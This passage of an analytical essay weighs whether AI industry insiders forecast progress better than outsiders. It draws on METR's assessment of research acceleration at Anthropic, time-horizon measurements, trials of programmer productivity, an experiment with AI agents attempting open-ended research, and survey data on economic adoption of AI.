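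Narayanan and colleagues were writing just after news outlets reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all run into trouble with their next models. Until then, industry leaders had assured everyone that larger models would keep bringing large gains for years. Within about a month the prevailing view had reversed, and many insiders now expected progress to come from letting models compute for longer before answering. Ilya Sutskever, probably the best-known believer in scaling, announced a return to an "age of wonder and discovery". Narayanan and colleagues found very little new information to justify the change.

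### The case against deference

Employees of frontier labs see new models early, but Narayanan and colleagues put this lead at a few months at most, which is minor in a three-year forecast. They argue that many companies are close to the state of the art and that some let anyone download their models. They also think that universities have as much AI expertise as companies, and that extending a trend line doesn't take much expertise. Forecasters need to understand business and society too, which engineers tend to neglect.

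They also distrust insiders' motives. Sutskever had reason to praise scaling while OpenAI was raising money. He started talking about training data running out only after he had founded a company with far less capital than its rivals. But the essay also describes insiders as people in a bubble who readily believe the hype they sell to everyone else.

Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, made a related complaint in her 2019 blog post *The AI Timelines Scam*. She objected that people around her defended short timelines with reasons they kept secret, on the grounds that sharing them might help somebody build AGI sooner. That worry may have been sincere, but others couldn't evaluate reasons they hadn't heard. Narayanan and colleagues add that when whistleblowers came forward, they revealed new facts about OpenAI's safety procedures but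 offered mostly the usual speculation about how dangerous the models were.

Parts of the 2024 essay look wrong in hindsight. It compared enthusiasm for reinforcement learning to the excitement of a decade earlier, when the method mastered Atari games but then failed to generalise, and it reported that the newer work had similar limits. It also questioned whether very long reasoning would ever help with real problems. Less than two years later, models that reason at length were settling Millennium Prize problems. The essay also expressed hope that an end to scaling would let startups and academics compete with big companies on fairly even terms, but the richest labs produced the most famous results of 2026.

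Other parts have aged well. Narayanan and colleagues declined to say that scaling was over. They expected long reasoning to help most where a computer can check the answer, as it has. They also noticed that reasoning models made poor agents. On their test, in which an agent must reproduce published research from its code, the best agent scored 38% with an ordinary model and 24% with a small reasoning model. They thought developers could fix this fairly easily and that AI might then build complete apps from a single request, which is roughly what happened. They made these forecasts without seeing any lab's private models, which gives some support to their claim that outsiders can forecast the technology too.

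### How long is a few months?

For released systems, "a few months" was about right. Raschka and Epoch AI found a gap of three to seven months for downloadable models, which shows how long rivals take to reproduce a capability. An outsider who only wants to know what AI can do doesn't have to wait that long, because anyone can pay to use the leading model on the day it comes out. A lab's lead over that outsider is the time it spends with a model before releasing it.

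This private lead may be growing. More than two dozen sources told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely, and staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The 2024 estimate assumed that labs would keep releasing what they built. If they stop, the private lead could grow to a year or more.

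Outsiders can still see some of what these systems produce, such as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that an Anthropic mathematician found with an unreleased version of Claude. Mills also reports that recent breakthroughs shocked the companies' researchers, who heard about them before everyone else but evidently hadn't expected them.

Even a short lead in information can matter if the pace of progress changes during it. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue for a single jump and no general acceleration, but the results of its internal models ruled that out. Outsiders may therefore have had nearly current information about how good AI was and still have been wrong about how fast it was improving, which matters much more over three years.

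### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best check on what insiders know is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which a small team spent 11 weeks on. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the team reviewed test scores for released and unreleased models, computing and staffing data, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. It did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

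The main published measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가* (2026), a summary on a Korean programmers' forum, reports that Anthropic's best models gained about 15 points a year until October 2025 and have gained about 29 a year since, 1.9 times the old pace (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Over three years, the new pace would add 87 points instead of 45, a difference of 42. Four months' early access to the models is worth about 10 points at the new pace. Knowing the new pace early would therefore have improved a three-year forecast far more than knowing the latest scores.

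The estimate is less certain than the interval suggests. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes other labs' models. The estimate also covers mostly well-specified tasks, and progress on those may not extend to other work.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. It also withdrew a check, included in the contract, on how it allocates its computing power, and METR admits that readers have to rely on METR's judgment more than is desirable. Taylor made a similar complaint in 2019, but an outside organisation has now seen the secret reasons, so they deserve a good deal more weight. METR adds, however, that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers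 were very unsure what it showed as a whole. If so, insiders have better data than outsiders but have not settled what it means.

Anthropic also had not given the public its full view. In August, it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less certain in a private version of the same report, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). There, its central estimate was just under two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also called a speed-up above two plausible. One indicator in the private report implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's July models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

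How much of the acceleration comes from AI is harder to establish. METR guessed about 80%. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what that would mean for the researchers. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted parts. Models improve through larger training runs and through better methods. If training runs grow no faster than before, methods have to improve by more than twice the old rate for overall progress to double, and Cotra allows for two to three times. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, then

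progress = √(work × experiments)

and with no extra experiments, tripling progress takes nine times as much work. Easy ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster, so Cotra settles on a speed-up of roughly tenfold for Anthropic's researchers, with wide uncertainty. Their informal reports put it at about twelvefold.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that when a company's researchers get faster, it will also give them more computing power for experiments. In the same formula, tripling both inputs would triple progress. By this reasoning, AI explains less than half of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in *training* compute wasn't the cause, but compute for experiments is separate. Tadepalli infers the extra experiments from Anthropic's incentives and has not seen its accounts. The check that Anthropic withdrew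 might have helped settle this.

Well-informed people had expected much less. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought even a fourfold speed-up of Anthropic's staff very unlikely and said that believing in one would radically shorten his timelines. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected overall progress to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. Mowshowitz, a blogger with no special access, wasn't surprised, because people at the labs had been saying for months that things were speeding up. On this question, someone who believed the insiders would have forecast better than someone who discounted them.

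### Programmers who felt faster

Insiders also claim to know AI from daily use. METR (2026) has the best-known evidence that such experience can mislead. Between February and June 2025, it had 16 experienced programmers work on their own open-source projects and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had expected to be 24% faster, and even afterwards they thought AI had made them about 20% faster. Economists and machine-learning researchers who hadn't taken part were further off, predicting that AI would cut task times by nearly 40%.

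The slowdown finding is out of date. METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025 and has since tried several other methods.

| When | Who took part | Result |
|---|---|---|
| February–June 2025 | 16 experienced programmers | Tasks took 19% longer with AI (range 2% to 39% longer) |
| From August 2025 | 10 of the same programmers | Tasks took 18% less time (range 38% less to 9% more) |
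| From August 2025 | 47 new programmers | Tasks took 4% less time (range 15% less to 9% more) |
| January 2026 | 7 of METR's technical staff | Estimated time savings of 1.5 to 13 times on tasks done with AI |
| February–April 2026 | 349 technical workers | Reported 1.4 to 2 times as much value, and three times the speed |
| November 2026 | People using a newer or an older model | The newer model gave a 1.8-times speed-up over the older one |

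METR considers the second trial a poor guide to the true effect, probably an underestimate. Some programmers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and the pay had also fallen from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the trial missed many of the cases in which AI helps most. METR also had trouble timing people who left an agent running and worked on something else.

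People may be able to correct the illusion once they know about it. Of all the groups that METR (2026) surveyed, its own staff reported the smallest gains. They use AI too, but METR suspects that knowing about the earlier trial made them more careful, though they may also have overcorrected. Seven respondents claimed on at least two measures that AI made their work ten or more times as valuable. METR could examine public output from two of them and was confident that both were exaggerating. Response rates were low, at about 2% for people METR emailed, so the averages may not describe programmers in general.

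METR (2026) compared the time its own staff spent on tasks using Claude Code with the time those tasks would have taken without it. The researcher responsible thinks the real productivity gain was substantially lower than the time savings suggest. If a task takes one hour instead of ten but wasn't worth ten hours, the gain is less than nine hours.

Anthropic has made the same kind of mistake in assessing risk. METR (2026) criticised the company's February risk report for relying on a survey of employees who used its model, because the survey was small, its questions were crude, and people find such questions hard to answer accurately. The twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff now report deserves similar caution. Cotra reached a similar figure by a separate method, but that method starts from an acceleration whose causes are still disputed.

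METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids the problem by measuring people's speed instead of asking them how fast they felt. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program for training a model. METR randomly assigned them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, both made by Anthropic. With Fable 5, people needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. A pilot study of one well-defined task can't show how much AI speeds up a whole laboratory, but the improvement from one model to the next is real.

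Programmers can also misjudge their company's speed even when they are right about their own. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms as they adopted coding assistants and then agents. Both tools made people more productive at writing code, but the amount of finished software didn't rise to match. With agents, the code piled up at the review stage, where colleagues took longer to check it, left more comments and sent more of it back. Much of the extra work falls on these reviewers rather than on the person who directs the agents and experiences the gain.

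### Forecasts of what AI could do

People who expected fast progress have forecast AI capabilities more accurately since 2021. That year Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had professional forecasters predict how AI would score on a set of competition mathematics problems. They expected 12.7% by mid-2022, but the best model scored 50.3%. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of achieving a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Williams notes that AI did so in July 2025. AI experts in the same tournament also badly underestimated the chance, but their 8.6% was nearly four times the superforecasters' figure.

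General forecasting skill evidently didn't make up for a poor sense of how fast the field was moving. Superforecasters do well partly by assuming things will change about as slowly as they usually do, and in AI since 2021 that assumption has led them to underestimate progress.

Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario for the years to 2026 did much better. More than a year before ChatGPT, he described chatbots that people would pay for because they were fun to talk to, and engineers who would chain a model's answers together to do longer jobs. He wrote it before he joined OpenAI, so private access can't explain his success. He took public trends seriously and worked out their consequences year by year. But readers remember this scenario because it turned out well, and forgotten ones may have failed.

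Insiders have both overestimated and underestimated how quickly AI would improve. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred in 2025, and its team then moved its dates later shortly before progress sped up. LeCun was at Meta when he made his failed prediction about objects on tables. In August 2025, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* suggested that, on recent trends, agents might match human researchers on months-long projects "in under a decade". Some forecasters now expect agents to reach that level within about a year.

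The newest expert panel, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives median dates for AGI around 2050, still far later than those common in San Francisco. Its superforecasters are no longer more sceptical than its experts. Both groups answered in the spring, before this year's Millennium Prize proofs and METR's assessment. Given how badly similar groups underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, these dates are more likely to be too late than too early. But a mathematics score is much easier to define than AGI, and no forecast of AGI has yet been tested as the Olympiad forecasts were.

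### Forecasts of what people would do with it

Insiders have a poor record of predicting how technology will change the world outside. In 2016 John Zimmer, the president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, expected driverless cars to provide most of its rides within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Both predictions failed completely, although Waymo now carries paying passengers without drivers. Narayanan and colleagues cite driverless cars as their main example of industry overconfidence and note that engineers tend to leave out how much experimenting on public roads a society will tolerate.

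Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario was wrong about a similar area. He expected AI-driven propaganda and censorship to split the internet into separate territories, each with its own political orthodoxy. AI hasn't divided the internet in that way, though people do live in political bubbles online. Aschenbrenner's forecasts were likewise more accurate on computing than on politics.

A more recent case is Dario Amodei's forecast in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. In February 2026, METR reported that Claude Code wrote about 4% of the changes that programmers submit to GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. That figure leaves out rival tools and any code that people copied from a chatbot, so AI's true share was higher, but it was nowhere near all code. By then Amodei had said that the 90% figure was true of many teams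 at Anthropic. His forecast was fairly good for his own company but wrong for almost all others, which is the mistake we would expect if the charge of parochialism were right.

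## Do gains in code and mathematics carry over to open-ended work?

Amodei's forecast about code went wrong because he generalised from Anthropic's programmers to programmers elsewhere. Insiders may be making a bigger mistake of the same kind when they generalise from programming to other work. AI is best at the work its builders do, and Karpathy has pointed out that it is improving fastest there. If skill at code and mathematics carries over to other work, insiders are seeing early what everyone will see later; otherwise they are judging the whole economy by an unusual trade.

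Researchers call a task verifiable if a computer can check the result, as when code must pass a software test. They distinguish such tasks from open-ended ones, such as choosing and carrying out a research project, which are long and have no automatic check.

### Why code and proofs came first

Reinforcement learning, which the labs now rely on heavily, needs a reward. In a common version, a program scores several attempts at the same problem, and training reinforces those that score above the average. Suppose three of ten attempts pass a test and score 1, while the other seven score 0. The average is 0.3, so training reinforces each success with a weight of 0.7 and discourages each failure with a weight of 0.3. If all ten fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

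Software tests and proof checkers can produce these scores continuously without anyone reading the attempts. A good choice of research direction is much harder to reward because success is ill-defined and slow to confirm, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. A lab might wait a year for a single score, and even then the project might have succeeded by luck. Developers can ask a person or another model to grade the work sooner, but training may then produce work that gets higher grades without being any better.

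### From minutes to a working week

The best-known measure of progress on verifiable tasks is METR's time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation runs each model on every task six times and fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person time *t*, the model's chance of success is

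1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where *h* is the model's time horizon and β sets how fast success falls off as tasks get longer.

The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, not how long it can work unattended, as people often assume. Agents usually finish several times faster than a person would. METR times people who are new to the task, like a contractor on the first day, so the project's regular programmer might need much less time.

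Until recently, METR couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated the measurements with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. Progress has been faster than some METR staff expected. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a January forecast that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with about a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours.

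The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 40-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

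Doublings of the time horizon also aren't all equally hard. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes the early part of METR's curve look less impressive, but the recent gains are all beyond 30 minutes.

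For most employers, the 50% success rate matters more than either correction. If the horizon for 80% success is still about a fifth of the horizon for 50%, as it was in METR's 2025 study, a 40-hour horizon shrinks to 8 hours at 80% success and, by the same formula, to less than 15 minutes at 99%. The last figure is only a rough extrapolation, since METR says it would need many more tasks to measure such high reliability. Still, the drop shows how a model that finishes a week's work half the time can be a poor choice for a job in which mistakes are expensive.

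### The proofs of 2026

The gains in mathematics are harder to dispute. On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The problem is whether a smooth flow, under the equations for the flow of fluids, can break down, with speeds becoming infinite. OpenAI's proof shows that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), and a computer has checked it. In November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge used AI heavily to prove that speeds can become infinite with no outside force, as Terence Tao described in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026).

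That same month, a mathematician at Anthropic working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed. Others have since verified the proof independently. Williams thinks it might be the most important advance in mathematics in a century.

Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours comes to about a hundred years of agent time. A proof checker makes an effort on that scale practical because it can pick out a valid proof even if nearly all the attempts are worthless. A company with 10,000 proposed business strategies has no equivalent tool, so people would have to read them.

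Still, the proofs are some evidence that skill carries over to less verifiable work. A checker can't identify a promising line of attack, so people or models had to make many good choices that no program could score at the time. In the Riemann case, we don't know how many of those choices the mathematician made. Mathematicians working on a famous problem also know from the start what would count as success, whereas researchers in most fields have to decide both what counts as success and whether the question is worth asking.

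### Two rejected papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, left those decisions to AI agents. Their project, CRUX, gave the agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to the NeurIPS conference but were not yet public, so the agents couldn't find the answers online. One paper, from a team at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, is about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other, led from the University of Toronto, is about how to detect when the data in a table no longer resembles the data a model learned from.

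The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, with software called OpenClaw that gave the model tools and let it delegate work. Each had six days, full web access, rented graphics chips and $3,000 to spend on running the model. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's version as if reviewing it for a conference.

| | Personas | Tables |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
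| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

The personas paper got its best mark for originality, and both agents started with hypotheses close to the authors' own. They went wrong in testing them, using small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and abandoning the most ambitious ideas within ten hours. The agent working on tables tried a few signals that failed and concluded that no such signal could work, which its reviewer called "a huge leap". The other agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. Neither spent even half of its $3,000 budget.

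The agents could also consult AI reviewers, which pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents responded mostly by adding caveats, and both papers ended up over the conference's page limit.

The agents did much better at the engineering. They repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and collected reviews by email. Nine of the eleven collaborators who gave a prediction beforehand had expected the agents to run into errors they couldn't recover from, so most had underestimated how well programming skill carries over to the messy work of keeping computers running.

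Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. But the alternative, anonymous peer review, is also a weak test. When two NeurIPS committees judged the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Anonymous reviewers have also accepted AI-written papers, including one of three that the company Sakana submitted to a 2025 workshop. Developers can submit many papers and announce only the successes.

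A more serious problem is that the original authors spent months on their questions. A model with a horizon of a week or less ought to fail at a job that takes months, even if open-ended work is no harder for AI than code. Still, the agents stopped early with money left, which points to poor judgment. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and its own Codex software, and saw nearly all the same failures. Labs have released stronger models since, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test regularly.

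METR has tested models' judgment directly. It had models design new AI evaluations and found none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports, and models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated the evaluation designs "clearly below the bar" a year ago and now puts newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above" it. Presumably a design can meet METR's minimum standard without being useful. So judgment is improving, though METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

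### Tests on real office work

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks more ordinary than producing academic papers, drawn from the everyday work of the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two models that lead its own index of benchmark scores. One small research group doesn't represent the whole economy, but this gap between benchmark scores and performance at work is revealing because Epoch's staff know these models well and would gain from handing work to them.

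OpenAI reported a similar result in November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), a study of how its own researchers use agents. Its models did worse on tasks that employees had actually assigned than on METR's original, more verifiable tasks. The writer Ramez Naam compares horizons at 80% success in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). His ratios imply horizons of about 12 minutes for real tasks at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while benchmark scores would suggest horizons 33 and 41 times as long for the same models.

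That sounds devastating for short timelines, but exponential growth closes large gaps quickly. If real work lags behind benchmarks by a factor of *k*, and both horizons double every *d* months, then real work reaches today's benchmark level after

d × log₂(k) months

With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap amounts to a delay of about 18 months. Even a 133-fold gap, which Naam gets by comparing OpenAI's figure with the best model available in September, would mean a delay of only about two years.

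So the size of the gap matters less than whether it is growing. Naam says it is, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would predict. Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between verifiable and open-ended tasks. METR, however, found similar exponential trends in other domains, though they started from different levels. But it also found that performance is substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole than when it is scored automatically.

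Naam raises a very good question, but his evidence that the gap is growing is thin. It covers only four months, and his benchmark horizons are converted from an index of scores rather than measured by METR. Employees also tend to hand over harder jobs as agents improve, which could keep the measured horizon flat while the agents get better. And some of the tasks may be impossible for anyone. If 15% of them are, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, and if more than 20% are, no agent can reach 80%.

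### Can AI learn what it needs inside a lab?

The disagreement over whether gains in code and mathematics carry over to open-ended work is partly about where AI has to learn. Cotra and Narayanan debated this for Asterisk in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*. Narayanan thinks the outside world limits how fast AI can improve. For example, an agent that books travel has to learn to handle all the odd cases, often in real organisations, where data comes in slowly and customers don't want to be experimented on.

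Cotra asked what would happen if AI trained mostly on code, games and simulations became very good at learning in general. It might then learn to book travel from a few examples, as a new employee does. Narayanan agreed that strong transfer from games to open-ended tasks, or a truly convincing simulation, would count heavily against his view. But Cotra pointed out that nobody has good tests of transfer, because outsiders don't know what the labs trained their models on.

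Narayanan added that the consequences of errors matter as well as the supply of data. A tool that writes a research report can be useful even if some of the report is wrong, because the reader can ignore those parts, but a shopping agent that buys the wrong thing has already spent the user's money. This explains why some products work well while others that seem no harder don't.

Cotra then proposed a hypothetical test in which a small team built an agent that could reliably plan a wedding, but only by checking everything three times, which made it too slow and expensive for anyone to buy. Narayanan said this would be "super convincing", since he didn't expect cost to remain a barrier for long. But he had seen nothing to suggest that more computing power alone would make agents reliable. Extra computing power has since helped reasoning models a great deal in mathematics, where they get clear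 feedback on whether they have succeeded, but such feedback is seldom available in wedding planning before the wedding itself.

Cotra and Narayanan differed most over what AI companies would do with a partial success. Cotra worries that companies will apply AI almost entirely to their own research, so that the outside world sees little change until a very capable system arrives. Narayanan expects the effects outside the companies to be gradual whatever happens inside them, but he said he would change his mind substantially if companies began to let AI lead teams, handle procurement and move large sums of money. By OpenAI's account, companies haven't gone that far. In September it said people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

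### Is AI research mostly code?

Insiders can accept most of this and still expect AGI soon. AI research consists largely of writing code, running experiments and measuring the results. If AI automates that work, they argue, its weakness at tasks like wedding planning won't last long, because the automated research will produce better systems.

They have some evidence. Agents have beaten human experts at speeding up the training of small language models and at using weaker models to train stronger ones. *Research acceleration* (2026), which OpenAI published in September, says the company has reached its goal of an automated research intern, which can do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had doubled even though agents still had the weaknesses CRUX found, so people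 working with agents can evidently go much faster while supplying the judgment themselves.

The CRUX researchers doubt that this is enough. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* predicts quick gains on measurable goals, such as making models cheaper to run, but no explosion. It appeals to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design that works like the economists' weak links. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor of *s*, the whole speeds up by

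1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Speeding up half the work of AI research a hundredfold only about doubles the overall pace. The same speed-up makes research about nine times as fast if it applies to 90% of the work, and about fifty times as fast if it applies to 99%. Amdahl's law supports the sceptics only if a substantial part of AI research is open-ended, and Kirgis and colleagues admit that they don't know how large that part is.

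The share could also change. If an AI reviewer could reliably tell good research from bad, developers could use its verdicts as a reward to train models on open-ended research, as they already do with programming. The CRUX experiment doesn't show that AI reviewers can tell the difference. Most of them rejected papers that deserved it, but both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done at least as well.

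## How fast is AI spreading through the economy?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, however fast its abilities grow. ChatGPT is now four years old, so there is enough data to start checking that prediction. Both sides can find figures that support their view, mainly because people use "adoption" to mean four things: how many people have tried AI, how many hours they use it, how many firms use it, and how much it has changed output or profit.

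Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a regular poll of US employees. The Census Bureau surveys US businesses, and Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) gives the survey's latest result. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) covers operating profit at organisations worldwide, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* covers US output per hour.

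| What it measures | Latest figure | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% | August 2026 | Gallup |
| Employees who use it daily | 16% | August 2026 | Gallup |
| Businesses that used AI in the past two weeks | 25% | Reported in December 2026 | Lichtenberg |
| Organisations reporting any effect of AI on operating profit | 37% | May–June 2026 | McKinsey |
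| Growth in output per hour | 2.1% in a year | Third quarter of 2026 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |

### Trying AI and using it

By the first measure, AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies did. In August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's launch, a survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that 40% of American adults used generative AI. The internet had reached only 20% two years after it opened to commercial traffic, and personal computers had reached 20% three years after IBM launched its PC in 1981. At work, however, generative AI spread only about as fast as the PC had.

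But the older technologies were much harder to start using. The cheapest IBM PC cost $1,565, so most people who bought one planned to use it a good deal. Getting online in 1995 took a computer, a modem and a subscription. Trying a chatbot takes about a minute on a phone that most people already own, and someone who has asked it for one recipe may count as a user, as may a programmer who runs agents all day. Axios adds that millions of people come across AI without choosing to, in search summaries and customer-service bots. First use mostly reflects how easy AI is to reach, and that is due as much to smartphones as to AI.

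Frequent use is lower but growing quickly. According to Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises*, 10% of employees used AI daily a year before Gallup's latest poll, and 45% used it at least a few times a year. Over the following year, daily use rose by 60%, while total use rose by less than a fifth. By comparison, the length of software tasks that AI can do grows about tenfold a year at METR's latest doubling time. The comparison is a little unfair because a share of employees can't exceed 100%, but the difference is still large.

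Daily use also varies widely by industry. It is 44% in technology, 29% in finance, 24% in professional services, and between 8% and 17% in the other seven industries Gallup tracks.

Regular users may not spend long with AI either. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than two-thirds regularly used AI, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week, or less than 4% of a 40-hour week. Executives aren't typical employees, but they decide how much firms spend on AI.

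### Which firms count as users

The Census Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI in the last two weeks "in any of its business functions". Until November 2025 it asked about AI "in producing goods or services", which excluded a firm that used AI only for its accounts. Tabarrok notes in *AI and Employment* (2026) that the new wording raised the reported share from about 10% to about 18%. Treating both sets of answers as one series would therefore show a sudden rise in adoption that did not happen. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, found that the wording changed again on 19 October 2026. Because of Trump's executive order, the form now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI" and explains that this used to be called AI.

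Under the broader wording, the share was between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). It has since reached 25%, 2.3 percentage points more than businesses had predicted six months earlier. Among firms with at least 250 employees, it rose from about 30% in February to 40.7% in October.

Other surveys find much higher adoption. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares the Census Bureau's estimate that 18% of firms used AI in late 2025 with a survey of executives, which implied that 78% of the workforce was at firms using AI. Allen attributes much of the gap to firm size, since most American firms are tiny but most people work for larger ones, which use AI more.

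Firm size explains only 14 points of the 60-point gap. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that weighting firms by their number of employees raises the bureau's figure from 18% to 32%. The rest of the gap presumably comes from who answers and what they count as use. An executive who has just bought an AI assistant for the whole company may report that the firm uses AI, while the person who fills in the government's form may think of the past two weeks and report that it doesn't.

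Payment records don't rely on people's memory. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that 55.9% of the American businesses tracked by the payments company Ramp paid for an AI product in September. But Ramp's customers are not a random sample of firms, and a business is counted even if it pays for only one cheap subscription.

### Profit and productivity

In McKinsey's survey, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one function, and eight in ten said AI had made them more productive. But the share reporting any effect on operating profit was essentially the same as a year earlier. Profit is an imperfect test of AI's economic effect, because if competition forces every firm to pass its savings on to customers, the economy gains without any firm's profit rising.

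Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said AI had not affected their firm's productivity in the past three years, and the same share reported no effect on employment. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or just under half a percentage point a year. That is close to Cowen's guess for economic growth and nearly seven times Acemoglu's estimate for productivity.

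National productivity growth is not unusual yet. The 2.1% growth in output per hour is close to the 2.2% average that the Bureau of Labor Statistics had calculated earlier in the year for the business cycle that began in late 2019. The previous cycle averaged only 1.5%, but the current one began three years before ChatGPT appeared. Single quarters are a poor guide because growth varies widely between them. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports a high annualised rate, but the rate was 5.2% in the same quarter of 2025.

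We shouldn't expect AI to have much visible effect on productivity at present levels of use. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found that Danish chatbot users saved an average of 3% of their time. If the 32% of American employees who use AI at least a few times a week all saved that much, the total would be about 1% of working hours. Spread over four years, this would add a quarter of a percentage point a year to productivity growth, too little to distinguish from the usual quarterly swings. With the PC, American productivity growth roughly doubled from about 1995, fourteen years after IBM's launch, and AI is only four years past the comparable point.

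### Jobs and earnings

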